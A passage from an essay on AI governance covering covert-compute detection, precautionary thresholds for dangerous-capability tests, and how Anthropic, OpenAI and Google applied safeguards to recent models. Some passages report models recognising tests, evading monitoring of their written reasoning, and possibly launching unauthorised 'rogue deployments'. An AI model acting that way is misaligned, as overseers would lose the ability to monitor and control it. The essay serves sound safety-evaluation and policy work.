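For example, suppose a forbidden training run would need 100,000 chips for three months, and a state has hidden 5,000. With current methods, the run would take five years on those chips. If better methods halve the necessary computing power every eight months, as in Epoch AI's central estimate, the state would finish soonest by waiting about 19 months and then training for just under a year, about two and a half years in total. Inspectors with a 50 percent chance of finding the chips each year would have a better than 80 percent chance of finding them before the run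 ended. If the state had hidden 30,000 chips, it could finish in ten months, and the inspectors' chance would fall to about 44 percent. On these assumptions, an inventory that might be missing 5,000 chips could be good enough, but not one that might be missing 30,000.

Inspectors also have to find forbidden training runs early enough to allow a response. Daley points out that discovering a run after somebody has trained and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

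The reply works less well when the danger doesn't require a new large training run. Someone who steals a capable model's weights needs far fewer chips to run it, or to train it a little further, than its developer needed to build it. Daley notes that a model can also gain abilities when its users give it more computing power to reason with. A chip inventory designed to detect large training runs would probably miss all of these cases, and inspectors might have no warning because copying the weights takes little time.

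## Deciding what to do when absence has not been shown

Most searches for a dangerous capability end without a firm answer. The model fails its tests, but the testers ran out of time, or the model may have recognised the test, or the company may have another, undeclared model. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. With evidence this weak, the decision depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

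### The burden of proof

A developer can add safeguards once someone has shown that the model has a dangerous capability, or it can follow a precautionary policy and add them once it can no longer rule the capability out. The two policies lead to the same decision when the tests are conclusive. When the tests are inconclusive, only the precautionary policy requires safeguards before release.

The choice of rule also affects how thoroughly developers test. If safeguards depend on proof of danger, a developer can avoid them by testing badly, because a weak test rarely finds anything. Under a precautionary rule, a weak test can't rule out danger, so a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards has a reason to run a strong one. It also has a reason to exaggerate how strong its test was, so outsiders still need to check the test.

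In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached one of the policy's capability thresholds, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

No test can reduce the probability of a capability to zero, so a precautionary rule needs a number. Suppose the probability that a model has the capability is p. Safeguards would cost C, and if the model does have the capability, they would avert harm worth H on average. The expected loss is p × H without safeguards and C with them. The developer should therefore act when:

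p > C / H

If the harm averted is 50 times the cost, the trigger is 1/50, or 2 percent.

H includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, a capable model without safeguards would have a 5 percent chance of leading to one, and safeguards would stop four in five such attacks. H is then $400 million, so safeguards that cost $8 million have a trigger of 2 percent. If they would stop only two in five, H is $200 million and the trigger rises to 4 percent.

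Even a good test may not lower the probability of a dangerous capability below a 2 percent trigger. In the earlier example of a test that catches 90 percent of capable models, a model's failure on the test lowered the probability that it was capable from 30 percent to 4 percent. That is still above the trigger, so the developer should add the safeguards. To get below 2 percent, the test would have to catch about 95 percent of capable models. A reader who started at 10 percent would need a test that catches 82 percent.

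Safeguards also differ in how likely a dangerous capability must be before they are justified. Logging a model's actions takes few resources and may be worthwhile when the probability is a fraction of a percent, while cancelling a release may make sense only at 20 percent or more. A developer that can't rule out a capability can therefore adopt some safeguards without cancelling the release.

The developer can also test again. In the example, a second test that catches 90 percent of capable models, and fails for different reasons from the first, would probably find nothing and reduce the chance that the model has the capability from 4 percent to about 0.4 percent. The developer could then do without the $8 million safeguards. The second test would save about $6 million on average, after allowing for the small chance that it finds the capability and for the risk that remains if it doesn't.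 It makes sense to keep the safeguards in place while the test runs and remove them afterwards if the result is good enough. The developer can't do this if it has already published the model's weights.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took roughly this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter safeguards than it had used before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, but began preparing them because it expected later models might.

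The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, Opus 4 did better in internal tests than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Anthropic concluded from this only that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* also reported. Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

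Anthropic's new safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Against misuse, the company added classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs as it runs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that repeatedly get past a model's defences, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Against theft, the company used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice.

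Anthropic said the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing, though they might sometimes block harmless questions. Even a small probability of harm on the scale of a biological attack would justify accepting these drawbacks, so the decision looks right. But Anthropic published no probability, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt it needed before applying the safeguards. The announcement also describes no outside review of the judgement.

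Anthropic's wording caused some confusion when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. It presented the step as one its policy allowed, and said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold. But the policy already required stronger safeguards for any model that the company had not found to be far enough below the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but the difference matters if the company has promised to do other things once a model reaches ASL-3.

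### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra in August 2026, and in that case the evidence soon became much stronger. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also at that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

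OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts. The announcement gave no scores and called the results preliminary.

OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release.

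Some of the pauses that summer had another cause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company halted certain training runs for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when it restarted the largest one under new security rules.

Over the following weeks OpenAI gathered three kinds of evidence:

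- **A public benchmark.** Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggested that it could turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the answers in training.
- **A newer version of the benchmark.** OpenAI built a set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all of them disclosed recently. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
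- **Tests led by experts.** Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. The best evidence for this is the expert-led tests, which produced working attacks on well-protected software. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against only a browser and an operating system. It inferred that Astra could attack many others, which was reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use.

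Outside testing by the security company Irregular confirmed that Astra was a big advance on Sol, but not that it had crossed the threshold. Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for Sol. However, it solved none of the test's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Until AISI reported Astra's success on Zero Energy in December, readers had to rely on OpenAI's own tests for evidence that it had crossed the threshold.

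If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have run Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. The precaution was therefore sensible, and would have been even if Astra had later turned out to be below the threshold, because OpenAI couldn't have known that on 7 August.

Once a company accepts that a model has a dangerous capability, it has to show that its safeguards work. In one test using prompts meant to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. Even with Astra's 8.5 percent failure rate, an attacker who could keep trying would succeed fairly soon, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts.

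### Several thresholds at once

Google reached a more hesitant conclusion about Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google first released the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and gave the US government early access.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, quotes the report's main finding. Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching three thresholds. They concern help with serious cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and "stealth and situational awareness", which could let a model evade human oversight. A model can approach a threshold and still be below it, so Google's statement is weaker than OpenAI's. Adding safeguards at this stage, if Google does so, is more cautious than adding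 them only once a model may have crossed a threshold.

The finding on stealth has the widest consequences. Google DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the model's lack of stealth and situational awareness. Google can't use that argument for Argon, so it has to argue that its monitoring and the model's training keep the risk low. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a "holistic" assessment of the risk of losing control and lists the assessment's key assumptions. It also covers independent outside testing for biological and other weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

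Mowshowitz objects to the holistic approach, in which a company runs many tests and then judges the results as a whole. He thinks it works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that wants only to appear safe. He considers the leading companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything and that he often couldn't tell what Google's scores meant. Tests that find no dangerous capability are also less reassuring because, he reports, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did and can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning, though this makes it worse at hard tasks.

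His complaint about commitment is the stronger one. Judgement is unavoidable when the tests measure different things, but a company can still write down in advance which results would change its mind. Readers could then check whether the company kept to what it wrote.

A company may also be sure about one threshold and unsure about another. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity but only at High, the level below, in biology. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but wasn't confident of this. He said he would worry more if the model were not already Critical in cybersecurity. His reasoning holds for safeguards that cover both risks, such as protecting the weights and monitoring what the model does, but not for a filter that blocks only hacking requests.

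### Objections to precaution

Besides costing a company money, safeguards can hinder useful work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Limits on Astra's hacking ability also prevent some businesses and government agencies from using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. This loss can be serious. Google said early testers used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed sensitive personal information, and that other advanced models had missed it.

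The decision rule can account for this, because C should include the harm from attacks that defenders would otherwise have prevented. If that doubles C, the trigger in the example rises from 2 to 4 percent. Developers can also lower C by giving vetted defenders more access than the public, as OpenAI and Google both did. That seems better than giving the capability to everyone or to no one.

Another objection is that a precautionary rule would always be triggered, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose model lacks a capability. This is true of a rule triggered by any doubt at all, but not of one triggered only when the probability that the model has the capability exceeds a stated level. In practice, companies still rule out the need for stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did for ASL-3 with Sonnet 3.7 and for ASL-4 with Opus 4.

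False alarms will still be common. If a developer adds safeguards every time the probability is exactly 2 percent, 49 out of 50 of the models will lack the capability. The rule is still worthwhile because the safeguards on the fiftieth model avert harm worth 50 times what one set of safeguards costs, but after so many false alarms, colleagues and customers may stop believing the warnings. Developers can limit this by making safeguards provisional and removing them when better tests lower the probability.

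The rule stops being useful when the possible harm is enormous. If the harm is a million times the cost of the safeguards, the rule requires them whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above one in a million. To get below that threshold, a reader who starts at 10 percent would need a negative result from a test that catches 99.999 percent of capable models, and no test comes close. More testing then can't change the decision, so the developer should treat the safeguards as permanent and spend the testing money on making them cheaper and better.

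The most serious objection is that companies make the decision themselves, using their own estimates of the probability, the harm and the cost. Safeguards would reduce their revenue, while other people would suffer most of the harm. A company that would bear only a tenth of the harm could, in good faith, apply the rule to its own interests and act only when the probability reached 20 percent instead of 2 percent.

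Companies can also change their rules. According to Axios, Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. That may be true of a long pause, but it is a much less convincing reason to skip classifiers or better security, which don't stop a company from competing. Google likewise states in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that it expects the framework to change substantially as its understanding improves. Some revision is sensible in a field this new, but unless a company publishes each change and the reasons for it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or lowered its standards.

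Company discretion is a problem under either rule, because a company that waits for proof also decides what counts as proof. The remedy is to take some of these decisions away from the company. A regulator could set the trigger to account for harm to everyone, and independent evaluators could estimate the probability. Until then, companies could at least replace words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with numbers. None of the companies discussed here published a probability with its decision.

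### What a report of absence should contain

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a claim that a model lacks a capability needs six things from the supporting report. The example below uses invented results for the claim about network attacks from earlier sections.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person with no security training, using the checkpoint with this hash, takes over the 32-step test network in fewer than one attempt in twenty |
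| Access | Outside evaluators had 20 business days, a version without refusals and permission to train it. The company kept the weights |
| Effort | All 59 attempts failed, with 100 million tokens each. Results stopped improving at 60 million. Training on similar tasks made no difference |
| Detection probability | The same methods brought out the ability in 17 of 20 models known to have it |
| Not checked | Expert users, other networks, stolen weights and any models the company did not declare |
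| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the company changes the weights or tools, or if somebody publishes much better agent software |

Reports leave out the detection probability more often than any other part, yet it lets readers with different starting estimates reach their own conclusions. Here it is 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. A reader who began with a 10 percent probability that the model was capable should lower it to 1.6 percent, just under the 2 percent trigger. One who began at 30 percent should lower it only to 6 percent and ask for safeguards. Because 20 models is a small sample, the true detection rate could be as low as about 62 percent, which would leave even the first reader at 4 percent. The developer in this example therefore has decent evidence, but not enough to go without safeguards.

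The list of things not checked should be specific enough for a reader to act on. After publishing its system card for Astra, OpenAI added a warning that its failure to observe misbehaviour in tests "does not establish reliability across settings". This warning is correct and worth stating, but it would be true of any model. A statement such as "We did not test expert users" is more useful, because a customer who employs experts knows that the result doesn't apply to them.

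An outside reviewer should then assess each claim separately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, is a good model. For each claim, METR assesses how rigorous the analysis is and whether Anthropic provided enough information, and states whether it agrees. METR can therefore agree with a claim while finding the published case for it weak, which a single overall verdict would hide.

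The reviewer may need to see more than the public. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore judge whether Anthropic had redacted anything that mattered to the argument.

A report needs different expiry rules for an existing checkpoint and for the models that follow it. The weights of a finished checkpoint don't change, so its report should lapse mainly because of events, such as new tools, better scaffolding, a leak of the weights, or someone else succeeding with the same model. For later models, a developer can state in advance the conditions under which the old report would still cover them. Anthropic (2025) did this in its sabotage report, which was mainly about Claude Opus 4, and found that Claude Opus 4.1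 met the conditions.

A claim about a company's models in general also needs a date. Suppose its best model can complete cyber tasks that take an expert two hours, and the threshold is 16 hours, or three doublings away. At the doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, the company would have had two years before its models reached the threshold, but at AISI's February 2026 estimate, it would have had only 14 months. Because the estimate changed so much in three months, a cautious company would have retested within six months.

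Even that can be too long. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below its High level for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level when it was released less than three months later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", copies that run without permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially in the coming months and planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

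An expiry date does little unless something happens when it passes. The simplest arrangement is for the safeguards to return automatically if nobody has renewed the report. A developer that wants to keep them off then has to pay for a new test, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anything has changed.
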